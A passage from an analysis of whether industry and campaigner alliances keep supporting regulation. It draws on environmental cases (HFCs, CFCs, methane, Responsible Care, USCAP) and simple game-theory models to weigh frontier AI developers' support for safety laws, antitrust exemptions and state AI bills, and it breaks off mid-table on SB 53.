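The 2020 law, the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, had unusually broad support. *Bipartisan HFC Bill Gets Socially-Distanced Senate Hearing*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, lists 34 Senate sponsors, split equally between the parties, and backers ranging from the NRDC to the US Chamber of Commerce. A Bloomberg Law opinion piece, *Hydrofluorocarbons legislation would be a climate win now*, says that industry and environmental leaders drafted the law together, which would make this an open alliance. The Chamber's support was a little more tentative than that suggests. In *The Business Community's Comments on HFC Phasedown Legislation* (2020), the Chamber told senators it wanted to work towards a "consensus compromise".

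Environmental groups got a large cut in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a class of greenhouse gases. The House version would have reduced HFC production and consumption by 85% by 2036, compared with the 2011 to 2013 average, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *Most Industry Stakeholders Support HFC Reduction Bill*. EPA gained powers it had lacked, since older law gave it no express authority to regulate HFCs, according to *The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act* (2021), an overview by the manufacturers' trade association AHRI.

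Manufacturers expected to make money from the HFC phase-down. A fact sheet from the Office of Rep. Tonko, one of the sponsors, cites a University of Maryland study which found that it would create 33,000 manufacturing jobs, add $12.5 billion a year to the economy and raise the industry's exports by 25%. Sponsors tend to choose flattering forecasts, but the companies did have replacements ready to sell, and NRDC's *Bipartisan HFC Phasedown Bill Introduced in U.S. Senate* says they had invented many of them.

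In this case, there is some sign that the partners kept pushing after the law passed. AHRI's *HFC Phasedown Implementation* lists petitions to EPA under the AIM Act from AHRI, NRDC and a third group, EIA. A manufacturer that has already redesigned its air conditioners loses sales to any rival that keeps making the old kind, so clear deadlines for everyone protect its investment. The wartime price controls Scholz describes worked in a similar way.

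The law also gives the partners a shared interest in stopping smugglers. EPA's first step was to propose a system of allowances for producing and consuming HFCs, according to Industry Today's *New Law on Refrigerants Will Impact Many Industries*. As the number of allowances falls, legal HFCs should become scarcer and more expensive, which makes illegal imports more profitable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a container of HFCs costs $100,000 abroad and sells for $300,000 in the United States. A smuggler makes $200,000 if it gets through and loses $100,000 if customs officers seize it. With no other penalty, smuggling pays unless they catch at least two containers in three. If a fine of $900,000 comes on top, it stops paying when p, the chance of getting caught, satisfies

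p × $1,000,000 ≥ (1 − p) × $200,000

which means that officers have to catch only one container in six. Companies that hold allowances lose business to smugglers and know the trade, so they should be willing to pass on tips. If those tips raised the detection rate from 10% to 20%, smuggling would no longer be worthwhile.

The vape market shows that a shared interest in enforcement may not be enough. Altria and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids both want illegal imports off the market, but thousands of illegal products are still on sale. Their agreement doesn't provide more customs officers. HFCs might be easier to control because fewer companies make and service the equipment that uses them, while any shop can sell vapes.

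The difference between Altria and the refrigerant manufacturers probably has more to do with how enforcement affects their businesses than with how sincere they were. The manufacturers could comply by selling a newer product, but Altria has to wait for permission to sell its newer products while other companies sell theirs without permission. A developer deciding whether to keep supporting an AI law will presumably also consider how enforcement affects its business, and it may change its mind when the agency first delays one of its models.

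### What citizen suits add

If campaigners can't rely on companies to defend enforcement, they may have to do more of it themselves. Studies of the Clean Water Act, which limits what factories and sewage plants can discharge into American rivers, are a better guide to this than the three laws above. They can compare many plants under the same federal law, with and without active watchdogs.

The Clean Water Act lets citizens sue polluters. Neuman and Knight (2000), in *When Are Clean Water Act Citizen Suits Precluded by Government Enforcement Actions?*, explain that Congress restricted this right where the federal government or a state is already acting against the violation. People seem to use environmental citizen suits mainly against governments. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun (2021) found that challenges to major policies dominated this litigation, and suits against private entities made up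 18%. The turtle campaigners' case against the State Department was therefore fairly typical, although supporters of citizen suits often talk about catching polluters.

Langpap and Shimshack (2010), in *Private citizen suits and public enforcement*, found that private suits led agencies to monitor more but impose significantly fewer sanctions. This effect is hard to measure because groups may sue where an agency already enforces little, and comparing places would then make it look as if the suits caused the weak enforcement. To try to avoid this error, they used factors from the judicial system that affect the number of private suits but shouldn't otherwise affect the agency (known as instruments).

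Whether that is good for deterrence depends on the size of the second effect. Suppose an agency punishes 20% of violations and private suits independently punish 10%. If the agency carries on as before, the chance that at least one of them punishes a violation is

1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 28%

If the agency cuts back to 12%, the combined chance is about 21%, and nearly all of the benefit is gone. If it cuts back to 10%, the combined chance is 19%, which is lower than before anyone sued.

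The agency might spend the effort it saves on violations elsewhere, in which case crowding out isn't a waste. Part of the effect could also come from sensible coordination, since punishing the same violation twice does little good. The danger for a new agency is that a legislature sees active private groups and decides it can cut the agency's budget.

### Watershed groups without lawsuits

Many river groups collect samples, talk to landowners and plant managers, and organise clean-ups, but spend little time in court. Grant and Grooms (2017), in *Do Nonprofits Encourage Environmental Compliance?*, matched yearly records of inspections, violations and enforcement at industrial facilities with the number of watershed groups nearby. They too used instrumental variables, because groups may form where rivers are dirtiest.

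As the number of groups rose, governments inspected less, but firms committed fewer severe violations. Grant and Grooms conclude that the groups replaced some government effort by dealing directly with facilities. An earlier version in Grooms's doctoral dissertation, *Three Essays On Enforcement and Compliance with Water Regulation* (2013), found no change in enforcement actions or penalties, which fits the idea that the groups bypassed the regulator.

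Inspections fell in this study, but monitoring rose in Langpap and Shimshack's. This may be because a lawsuit embarrasses an agency into looking harder, while a quiet local group reassures it that someone else is looking. The two studies also measure different things, since a group can be present without suing.

A newer study, *Jurisdictional Failures and the Role of Nonprofits in Externality Regulation* (Grant and Langpap, 2026), finds that nonprofit groups can add to public enforcement. It looks at rivers just upstream of a state border, where the state has less reason to protect the water because most of the pollution will harm people in the next state. Between 1999 and 2019, state agencies took 37–39% fewer formal enforcement actions against facilities within 50 miles upstream of the border, although the paper's conclusion gives the figure as roughly 30%.

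Nearby groups reduced the shortfall in enforcement at the border, and they also increased formal enforcement further inside the state. One more group offset about 6.3% of the shortfall. If facilities in the interior faced 100 actions, similar ones near the border would face about 62, and an extra group would bring back two or three of the missing 38. An extra $100,000 of total spending by groups offset only about 1% of the shortfall. These effects are small, so it would take many groups to replace a missing regulator.

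To separate cause from effect, Grant and Langpap use spending by nearby arts and sports charities as their instrument. A generous community should have more charities of every kind, and a theatre shouldn't affect water pollution. The approach is clever, but one of their checks is puzzling. They report that arts and sports spending doesn't predict enforcement actions, and treat this as reassuring. But if that spending goes with more active river groups, and those groups produce more enforcement, the spending should predict enforcement too. Unless the check covers a different kind of action, it weakens the result on enforcement.

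The water quality result doesn't depend on enforcement records. Oxygen levels, a common measure of a river's health, were about 3–4% lower near borders, and groups reduced this gap too. *Private provision of public goods by environmental groups* (Grant and Langpap, 2018), an earlier paper by the same economists, also found that more groups led to cleaner water. Outside watchdogs therefore seem likely to improve compliance, but it is much less certain that they make agencies stricter.

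It would be unwise to let safety groups replace the enforcement agency. Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed the evidence on public enforcement in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* and found that it reduces both violations and emissions. AI safety groups also have less access to evidence than river groups, which can sample the water downstream of a factory. A safety group can test a model after its release, but it can't observe what happens inside the company before then.

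### Responsible Care

The chemical industry once tried to do without a regulator or an outside watchdog. Its trade association, which later became the American Chemistry Council, set up the Responsible Care programme in 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

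Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which included six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes called for companies to work on reducing pollution but didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so when King and Lenox studied the programme.

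King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members, using data on 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. Factories had to report their toxic emissions to the EPA. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of the industry. A plant that was predicted to emit 100 but emitted 120 counted as dirty for its type. This let them compare a large paint factory with a small one without treating the large one as careless just because it emitted more.

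Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to belong to the programme, as were large and well-known ones. These companies had the most to gain from a better reputation. After joining, members didn't improve faster than non-members, and in two of the four main analyses they improved significantly more slowly.

King and Lenox are careful about that last result. It was no longer significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies or facilities, so we shouldn't say that Responsible Care made its members worse. Members might also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, or have already made the easiest improvements. We can more safely conclude that the study found no benefit to members during years in which the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half.

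King and Lenox mention a kinder interpretation. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, perhaps because Responsible Care drew attention to them. If so, the programme's main effect was on firms outside it. Lenox later credited the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which one scholar judged highly successful. The institute had few members, which faced little competition. More importantly, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed it, so an operator that ignored its peers risked having its plant closed. The institute twice passed its assessments to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Under Responsible Care, a chemical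 company that ignored its peers could expect an offer of help instead.

By 2002 the industry said it had replaced the old Responsible Care codes and brought in a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which King discusses the research, says that effective programmes rely on impartial compliance checks and on either pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. An AI developer's published safety framework resembles the early Responsible Care codes when the developer sets its own targets and reports on its own progress. King's recommendations are fairly close to the FRONTIER Act's combination of company frameworks, outside audits and government penalties, as long as someone imposes the penalties.

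### Why three laws can't settle the question

The tobacco, chemicals and HFC laws all passed, as did the 13 laws that DeSombre first examined. Leaving out alliances that broke up before a law passed makes joint support look more stable than it is, at least in the period before the president signs.

The effect of joint support is also hard to separate from the effect of having an easy problem to solve. Refrigerant manufacturers supported the AIM Act, which limits HFCs, partly because they could already make the replacements and had been through a similar change when the world phased out CFCs. If compliance turns out to be good, the alliance may be part of the reason, but the conditions that made compliance cheap also made the alliance possible.

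Comparing compliance between laws that had joint support and laws that didn't can be misleading. Suppose 90% of firms comply with laws on easy problems and 30% with laws on hard ones, whoever supported the law. Companies are more willing to join campaigners on easy problems, so a larger share of jointly supported laws address easy problems. Jointly supported laws would then have higher average compliance, even though the joint support had no effect on it.

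| | Laws on easy problems | Laws on hard problems | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| With joint support | 40 | 10 | 78% |
| Without joint support | 10 | 10 | 60% |

Joint support had no effect on compliance in this example, but someone who looked only at the last column would think it raised compliance by 18 percentage points. To avoid this mistake, a researcher would have to compare laws on equally hard problems, and judge each problem's difficulty before knowing how well the law worked.

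Tobacco is a hard problem because the companies' profits come from the harmful product itself. Joint support for the tobacco law didn't lead to strict enforcement. This is only one case, and illegal vapes might have overwhelmed FDA even if Altria had supported the agency throughout. Still, it is evidence against assuming that a company that supports a law will also support the agency that enforces it.

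## Whether a small number of developers makes an alliance more stable

A frontier AI law might cover ten developers or fewer, whereas the FDA has to police thousands of vape products and the shops that sell them. A bargain with ten companies ought to be easier to keep than one with thousands.

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) is the classic explanation of why small groups organise more easily than large ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lobbying campaign costs $10 million and saves an industry $100 million. If four equal companies share the saving, each gains $25 million, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign. If a hundred share it, each gains $1 million and would rather let the others pay.

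Olson's argument applies whatever the group's goal is. If four developers can easily agree to share their test results, they can just as easily agree to fund a campaign against a law requiring them to share the results.

Concentration also has mixed effects on an alliance once it exists. With four developers, everyone can see when one of them launches a model early, but each partner is hard to replace. Suppose an alliance needs companies with three quarters of the market, and each company has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, whatever the others do. If four equal companies make up the whole market, the alliance can survive losing one, and has about a 5% chance of losing more that year. With twenty equal companies, it can survive losing five, and the chance of losing more is about 1%.

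### When a developer backs a deal

A developer deciding whether to back a deal with safety groups has to consider what would happen without one. Let D be the cost of the deal to the developer, S the cost of a stricter law, and p the chance that the stricter law passes if there is no deal. (In the compliance condition, p was the chance of punishment.) If having no law costs the developer nothing, it backs the deal when

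D < pS

If, for illustration, D = 40 and S = 100, the developer backs the deal when it thinks the stricter law has more than a 40% chance of passing. If the deal also binds its rivals, and the developer values that at 15, its net loss from the deal falls to 25 and the threshold falls to 25%.

Say the developer thinks the stricter law has a 50% chance of passing and backs the deal. Then an election makes the law less likely, and the developer lowers its estimate to 20%. The expected cost of having no deal is now 20, less than the deal's cost of 25, so the developer stops supporting the deal even though its terms haven't changed.

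In practice the developer might stay and ask for better terms. At 20% it would still accept a deal that cost it slightly less than 35, so it could offer to remain if safety groups dropped some of the requirements. A request for amendments may therefore be the first sign safety groups get that the threat is fading.

Safety groups can also weaken the threat of a stricter law. If they agree to stop campaigning for it as part of the deal, p falls once they stop. An alliance may therefore depend on other campaigners who refuse to join it and keep pushing for the stricter law.

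Olson's point about resistance fits into the same model. Suppose the developers could each spend 3 to fight the stricter law together and cut its chance of passing from 50% to 20%. Fighting would then have an expected cost of 23 each, less than the deal's net cost of 25. A hundred small developers would struggle to organise that fight, so the chance would stay at 50% and each would prefer the deal.

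Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful. A stricter law would probably bind rivals too, which reduces its net cost to 85 and raises the threshold from 25% to about 29%. Having no federal law would still cost developers money if the states pass different laws, or if a serious accident later leads Congress to pass something much harsher. Nobody knows p with any precision. Developers in the model care only about money, but some of the people who run these companies say they think AI could kill a great many people.

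### Sincere and strategic support

In *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?* (2015), political scientist Jonas Meckling examined how companies behaved while the European Union was creating its carbon market. He explains their strategies by whether a rule would help or hurt them and how much regulatory pressure they think they are under.

| | Little pressure for regulation | Strong pressure for regulation |
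|---|---|---|
| Rule would hurt the company | Opposes it | Hedges |
| Rule would help the company | Stays out of the debate | Supports it |

A company that hedges backs a moderate rule to avoid a worse one, as a developer does when it accepts a deal because p is high. Vormedal and Meckling (2023), in *How foes become allies*, call this strategic support and expect it to turn quickly back into opposition when the politics change. They expect sincere support to last longer, because the company would want the rule even without the threat of a worse one. In the model, a developer's support is sincere if it values binding its rivals at more than D, since it would then back the deal even if p were zero.

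Support can be sincere in this sense and still be self-interested, as it was when Yandle's eastern coal producers backed scrubbers. Vormedal and Meckling give the example of the English Factory Act of 1833, which restricted child labour. Large textile producers came to support it once they had steam-powered machines, because smaller water-powered mills still relied on children.

Vormedal and Meckling tell the two kinds of support apart by comparing a company's position with how it makes its money and checking whether it takes the same position everywhere. A company that praises a bill in public while its trade association works against it is probably a strategic supporter. But a company that would gain from a rule may also go quiet when the political mood turns against regulation, so if a developer stops mentioning a bill after an election, that doesn't necessarily mean it never wanted the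 bill.

According to Vormedal and Meckling, political pressure usually produces only strategic support, and sincere support tends to come later, after a law or a new technology has changed what is profitable. An AI developer that has already built a large testing team might sincerely support a testing requirement, because it would cost that developer little and its rivals a lot.

### Methane rules under three presidents

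American rules on methane leaks from oil and gas facilities are a good test of the threat model. The Obama administration introduced them, the Trump administration rescinded them and the Biden administration brought them back, so the threat changed while the policy stayed much the same. In *Breaking ranks*, Drahos uses internal documents that a congressional inquiry released and 71 confidential interviews to reconstruct what companies did.

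Under Obama, more than 30 companies and the industry's trade associations opposed the rules or asked for weaker ones. A few companies privately favoured federal regulation, but none said so in public. They needed their peers' cooperation on other issues, and companies that broke with the others on particular provisions could be shut out of trade association discussions. "We weren't going to take on API," one executive told Drahos, referring to the American Petroleum Institute.

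Under the threat model, support should have collapsed when Trump moved to abolish the rules. Most of the industry welcomed the change, but 12 companies, beginning with ExxonMobil, publicly supported federal regulation for the first time. By then, finding and fixing leaks had become cheaper, and investors were pressing large companies to cut their emissions, so a rule would mostly require what these companies were already doing. Some of them also preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state ones. In the model's terms, D had fallen so far that p no longer mattered much.

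When regulation returned under Biden, the American Petroleum Institute supported it too, which looks much more like hedging.

The 12 companies may deserve a little less credit than this suggests. They supported some kind of regulation, but Drahos couldn't establish how strict a rule they would have accepted. One executive he interviewed thought some of the companies took a different position in private.

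Drahos also reports that executives feared that supporting a mild rule would make stricter ones more likely, a problem he calls precipitation risk. The threat model leaves this risk out. If backing a deal raises the chance of a much stricter law in five years, the true cost of the deal is higher than D.

Peer pressure is probably strong in an industry as small as frontier AI, where offending two rivals may mean offending half the industry. That pressure can also change direction quickly. Irja Vormedal proposed in 2011 that business support for climate rules could snowball once it reached a critical mass, and she returns to the idea in *A Snowball’s Chance in Hell?* (Cambridge University Press). In an industry of five developers, three might be enough to reach that critical mass.

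### DuPont and the ozone layer

Only a few large companies made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol later restricted because they damage the ozone layer, and DuPont made the most. In the early 1980s these companies and their customers used an industry alliance to resist further American limits, and DuPont cut back its research on substitutes when new rules looked unlikely.

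By 1986 the science had become more worrying and an environmental lawsuit had pushed the EPA towards a decision. That year DuPont came out in favour of international limits. In 1988, after the countries had agreed the Protocol, it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

This fits the threat model well. The chance of regulation had risen, and CFCs were a small part of DuPont's sales, so D was modest. International limits were also worth a lot to DuPont because they bound its rivals. Substitutes cost more than CFCs, so customers had little reason to switch while another company still sold the old product. Once DuPont was investing in substitutes, it had a commercial reason to want the limits enforced.

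The number of companies explains much less, because the same few producers resisted regulation for years and then accepted it. Having so few probably made the phase-out quicker to arrange and easier to monitor, but it didn't determine whether they opposed regulation. AI developers may have no equivalent of a substitute chemical that the law makes profitable, and safety testing adds a cost to the product they already sell.

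### The US Climate Action Partnership

The US Climate Action Partnership was an open alliance between large companies and environmental groups. It was launched in 2007 to seek a national limit on greenhouse gas emissions, with a market in permits to emit. The partnership's draft became the model for the Waxman-Markey bill, which passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but not the Senate.

Many members had good reasons to dislike such a law. American Electric Power generated 84% of its electricity from coal, and Duke Energy nearly 70%. Vormedal and Meckling classify the support of both utilities, and of the oil companies BP, Shell and ConocoPhillips, as strategic. Duke's chief executive, Jim Rogers, once said that a company could "jump in front of the parade and pretend it's yours". The five companies wanted enough free permits to cover most of their costs, and several stayed in industry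 bodies that worked against the legislation.

A few members had more to gain. Exelon generated over 90% of its electricity from nuclear power and expected a net benefit equal to 36% of its operating income. Exelon and Pacific Gas & Electric, another low-carbon member, both left the US Chamber of Commerce in protest at its opposition to climate regulation. Giving up their membership made their support for regulation easier to believe.

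The reluctant members stayed because they expected regulation anyway. Both candidates in the 2008 presidential election had promised climate legislation, several states were setting up their own schemes, and the EPA said it would act alone if Congress didn't. In January 2010 the Democrats lost the Senate seat that had given them the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the partnership the following month. The timing fits the threat model, although ConocoPhillips complained that the bills treated refineries unfairly, which could have been reason enough to leave. The EPA's threat also remained, so p for regulation of some kind was still above zero.

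The companies that never joined probably did more damage. ExxonMobil spent $29 million on lobbying in 2009 and the Chamber spent $145 million, though presumably not all of the Chamber's money went on climate. An alliance can lose even if its members stay loyal, if enough of the industry is outside it. A small industry might help here, because an alliance of three or four frontier developers would include much more of its industry than the partnership did. But investors and companies that supply or use AI can also fight a bill.

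### Whether a developer stays

Even after the alliance gets the law passed, a developer can still gain by leaving, for instance by launching a model without the agreed tests or by lobbying to weaken the law while its partners defend it. Economists treat this as a repeated game, in which each side keeps to the agreement for fear of losing future cooperation.

Let B be what the developer gains each year from staying, G its one-off gain from leaving, and δ the weight it gives to next year compared with this year. At δ = 0.8, a gain next year is worth 80% of the same gain now. Adding up all the future gains gives B/(1 − δ), so the developer stays if

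B/(1 − δ) ≥ G

With the illustrative values B = 2 and G = 10, the developer stays if δ is at least 0.8. If it cares less about the future and δ is 0.7, staying is worth only about 6.7, less than G, so it leaves.

The condition assumes that the others notice at once. If they took an extra year to find out, and the developer gained another 10 in that year, the developer would need a δ of about 0.89 to stay. Quick detection is an advantage of having few developers, at least for things people can see, like a launch date. But rivals can't easily see whether a developer cut its testing from twelve weeks to four.

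The condition also assumes that a developer that leaves is never readmitted. This is hard to believe in a small alliance, because the other members can't replace it. If they would readmit it after two years, it would lose three years of gains by leaving, worth at most 6, so even a perfectly patient developer would leave to get the 10. To deter it from leaving, they would have to keep it out for at least four years, which will be difficult for campaigners who need that company to pass the next bill.

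A law with penalties makes an alliance easier to sustain. For the developer with a δ of 0.7, leaving was worth 3.3 units more than staying, so an expected punishment of 3.3 would offset the difference. With the 20% chance of punishment from the compliance example, this takes a fine of about 17. Credible enforcement can therefore help hold an alliance together, in addition to the alliance helping to make enforcement credible.

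### The safety talks of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit. Business Today cites a report that the three companies are working on an industry standards body, and says Sam Altman told employees they would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead.

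Safety groups aren't part of these talks, so the talks aren't a mixed coalition. The planned body would have few members, like the nuclear industry's safety institute, but its members compete with each other and no regulator backs it yet.

Cooperation between competitors may also violate antitrust law, which forbids companies to agree to restrict what they sell. A joint decision to delay new models could look like such an agreement. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who called for an intentional slowdown that month, wrote that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Lehane thought the three companies didn't need one.

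They may have been talking about different things. Antitrust experts quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* point out that American authorities have already said companies may share information about cybersecurity. That is reassuring for companies that meet to discuss a new kind of attack, but less so for companies that agree not to release a model before March. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as one for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is very different from Amodei's wording.

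Developers can support a law together without an antitrust waiver. American courts generally protect joint lobbying from antitrust claims, even when competitors lobby for a rule that would hurt their rivals. If Congress required a delay before each launch, developers could comply without an agreement among themselves. The waiver therefore matters most for private agreements that no law enforces.

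Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He compared asking for both to digging a moat. Koenig (2026), in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, reports this as doubt about the companies' sincerity. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion and that the president would set AI policy.

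His suspicion makes economic sense. If a few companies agree to slow down, they can lose customers to newcomers, so the agreement is much safer for the companies if regulation keeps newcomers out. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar complaint about a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies, so it has its own interest in the outcome.

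However, a slowdown that bound only the largest developers would give companies like Cohere time to catch up, which a cartel would normally try to prevent. Whether the exemption protects the incumbents depends on what they agree to and whether the accompanying regulation applies to small firms.

A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would allow much less than a slowdown. According to NDTV Profit, it would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

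Sharing this kind of information could make an alliance more stable by raising B, since each member would learn about dangers that the others had found. It wouldn't necessarily help members catch each other cheating, because a developer can share details of an attack without revealing how long it tested its latest model. An outside evaluator that visited every developer could catch cheating better, and rivals wouldn't have to see each other's plans. Safety groups might reasonably ask to attend the meetings or have the minutes published in return for supporting an exemption, since companies that meet regularly to discuss threats could also use the meetings to agree on what to resist.

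### Competition, owners and foreign rivals

The repeated-game condition is only as useful as the estimates of G and δ, which are mostly guesses for AI developers. The invented cases below illustrate how much these estimates matter.

| Case | B | G | Lowest δ at which the developer stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Rivals respond within weeks | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| An early lead grows over time | 2 | 20 | 0.90 |
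| Foreign rivals halve the value of staying | 1 | 10 | 0.90 |
| A growing lead and foreign rivals | 1 | 20 | 0.95 |

Ferguson called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" in August 2026, pointing to new models appearing almost every week, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Rivals that release models this often can respond quickly to a developer that leaves an alliance, which limits what it gains by leaving, though the chance to win customers by launching first may still be tempting. For example, a developer that earns an extra $200 million a month by launching early makes $600 million if the others need three months to catch up, but only about $100 million if they need two weeks.

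Short leads are reassuring only if they stay short. If a better model helps its developer build the next one faster, an early launch could be worth far more than a few weeks of sales, and might tempt a patient developer more than an impatient one. The repeated-game condition leaves this out because it treats G as a one-time gain.

Ferguson also said that the cost of building a competitive model appears to be falling. If he's right, the number of developers may not stay small. The alliance would have to persuade each newcomer to join or else compete with it, and safety groups that planned for five developers might have to deal with fifteen.

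A developer's δ depends on both its patience and how likely it thinks the alliance is to last. If it values next year at 95% of this year but sees only an 80% chance that the alliance and the law will survive until then, its effective δ is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is below the 0.8 it needs in the original example. A change of Congress or president can therefore make a developer act as if it had become less patient.

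A company's owners matter as well. *Fighting the Future* (Finnegan and Meckling, 2026) compared American companies in energy-intensive industries from 2012 to 2020 that were similar apart from their ownership. It measured opposition to climate policy by the share of a company's political donations that went to Republicans. Publicly traded companies opposed climate policy more than private ones. Companies with one large shareholder opposed it less, and those that paid out more to shareholders opposed it more. This is probably because managers who have to please impatient investors every quarter can't easily accept costs now for benefits later.

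Companies donate to Republicans for reasons other than climate policy, such as lower taxes. Finnegan and Meckling got the same results when they instead used lobbying spending and membership of groups that opposed climate policy, which makes the finding more convincing. Still, matching similar companies can't rule out every other difference between them.

If the pattern holds for AI, a developer is likely to become a less patient partner to safety groups after it lists its shares. OpenAI had held off on a listing in 2026, according to a headline in NDTV Profit. Alphabet, Google's parent, has been listed for years, but its founders control most of the votes, which may protect its managers from some shareholder pressure. A private developer can be impatient too, because if it needs to raise billions from investors every year, it has to show them rapid growth.

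Foreign developers affect B more directly. If American developers delay their launches and a Chinese competitor doesn't, they lose some customers and each year in the alliance is worth less to them. In the table, halving B raises the necessary δ from 0.8 to 0.9. A developer can also cite foreign competition as a respectable reason for leaving the alliance, and safety groups will find it hard to tell whether the reason is genuine.

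The Banks–Schiff bill might offset a little of this. If sharing information helps American developers stop foreign companies from extracting their data, it protects the lead that lets them delay without falling behind. But the bill does nothing about a foreign developer that builds a good model without copying anyone.

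## How developers and safety groups lined up on state AI bills

Congress hasn't passed a law on frontier AI, so the best evidence of what developers will support comes from the states. The table covers the main bills in California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. A dash means the entry is unclear.

| Bill | Main duties | Developers | Safety groups | Main amendments | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
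| California SB 1047 (2024) | Safety measures before training, outside audits, no release of models that pose an unreasonable risk | Anthropic cautiously for; OpenAI, Google and Meta against | For | Dropped a planned oversight body | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents | Anthropic for; OpenAI wanted other frameworks to count as compliance; Google took no public position; Meta funded a campaign against AI regulation in general | For | Dropped outside audits, covered fewer firms | Signed |
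| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Anthropic criticised an early version; OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final one | For | Moved closer to SB 53 | Signed |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | A liability shield for developers | OpenAI for; Anthropic against | – | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Yearly independent audits | OpenAI wants other states to copy it | – | – | Law, with audits from 2028 |
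| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Outside checks on AI | OpenAI backed a law on auditors as Newsom signed it | – | – | Newsom signed a law on auditors |
| Massachusetts economic development bill (2026) | Yearly audits, plus outside evaluations at least every 120 days | Anthropic for; OpenAI and Google against | For | Turned a plan to study audits into a duty | House and Senate negotiating |

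### SB 1047: amended and still vetoed

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have regulated how developers build their largest models as well as what they publish about them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) summarises the bill's requirements. Before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut it down fully. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and the attorney general could have asked for the unredacted records.

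Encode and Economic Security California Action, a group that campaigns on economic policy, were among the bill's sponsors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

Some of the opponents' arguments were about cost. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected to the fees that an early version of the bill would have charged developers to fund a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. The signatories also thought developers would have to guarantee, before training began, that nobody could misuse their models.

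The signatories also found a weakness in the threshold. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, but computing keeps getting cheaper. If one company spent $110 million on a model and a rival trained an equivalent one later, when computing cost 20% less, the rival would spend $88 million and the bill wouldn't cover its model. Legislators could have fixed this by lowering the threshold over time, so it was a better argument for amending the bill than for dropping it.

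In August 2024 Wiener revised the bill to appease technology companies, relying partly on suggestions from Anthropic. According to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), the revised bill no longer created a government oversight body. It did keep a smaller Board of Frontier Models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then wrote a letter listing what he saw as the bill's pros and cons. Among the pros, he said it would make developers adopt safety protocols and be honest with the public about them, which some companies hadn't done.

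The bill's supporters had given up an oversight body and received only cautious support from Anthropic in return. That may still have been a reasonable trade, because Anthropic might have opposed the bill without the changes. But no other large developer followed Anthropic. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched, favoured a veto because it thought the bill would burden developers who let anyone download their models. By the end, 165 companies and organisations had registered opposition.

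Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model. These objections had little to do with the oversight body or the industry complaints that the amendments had addressed.

### How SB 53 won support

After the veto, Newsom asked a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to advise him on regulating frontier models. In June 2025 the group recommended more transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener wrote these ideas into SB 53, which mostly required developers to publish their practices for handling catastrophic risks and follow them.

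SB 53 was strongest in July 2025, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Amendments on 29 August and 5 September then changed it considerably.

| | Before the amendments | In the final law |
|---|---|---|
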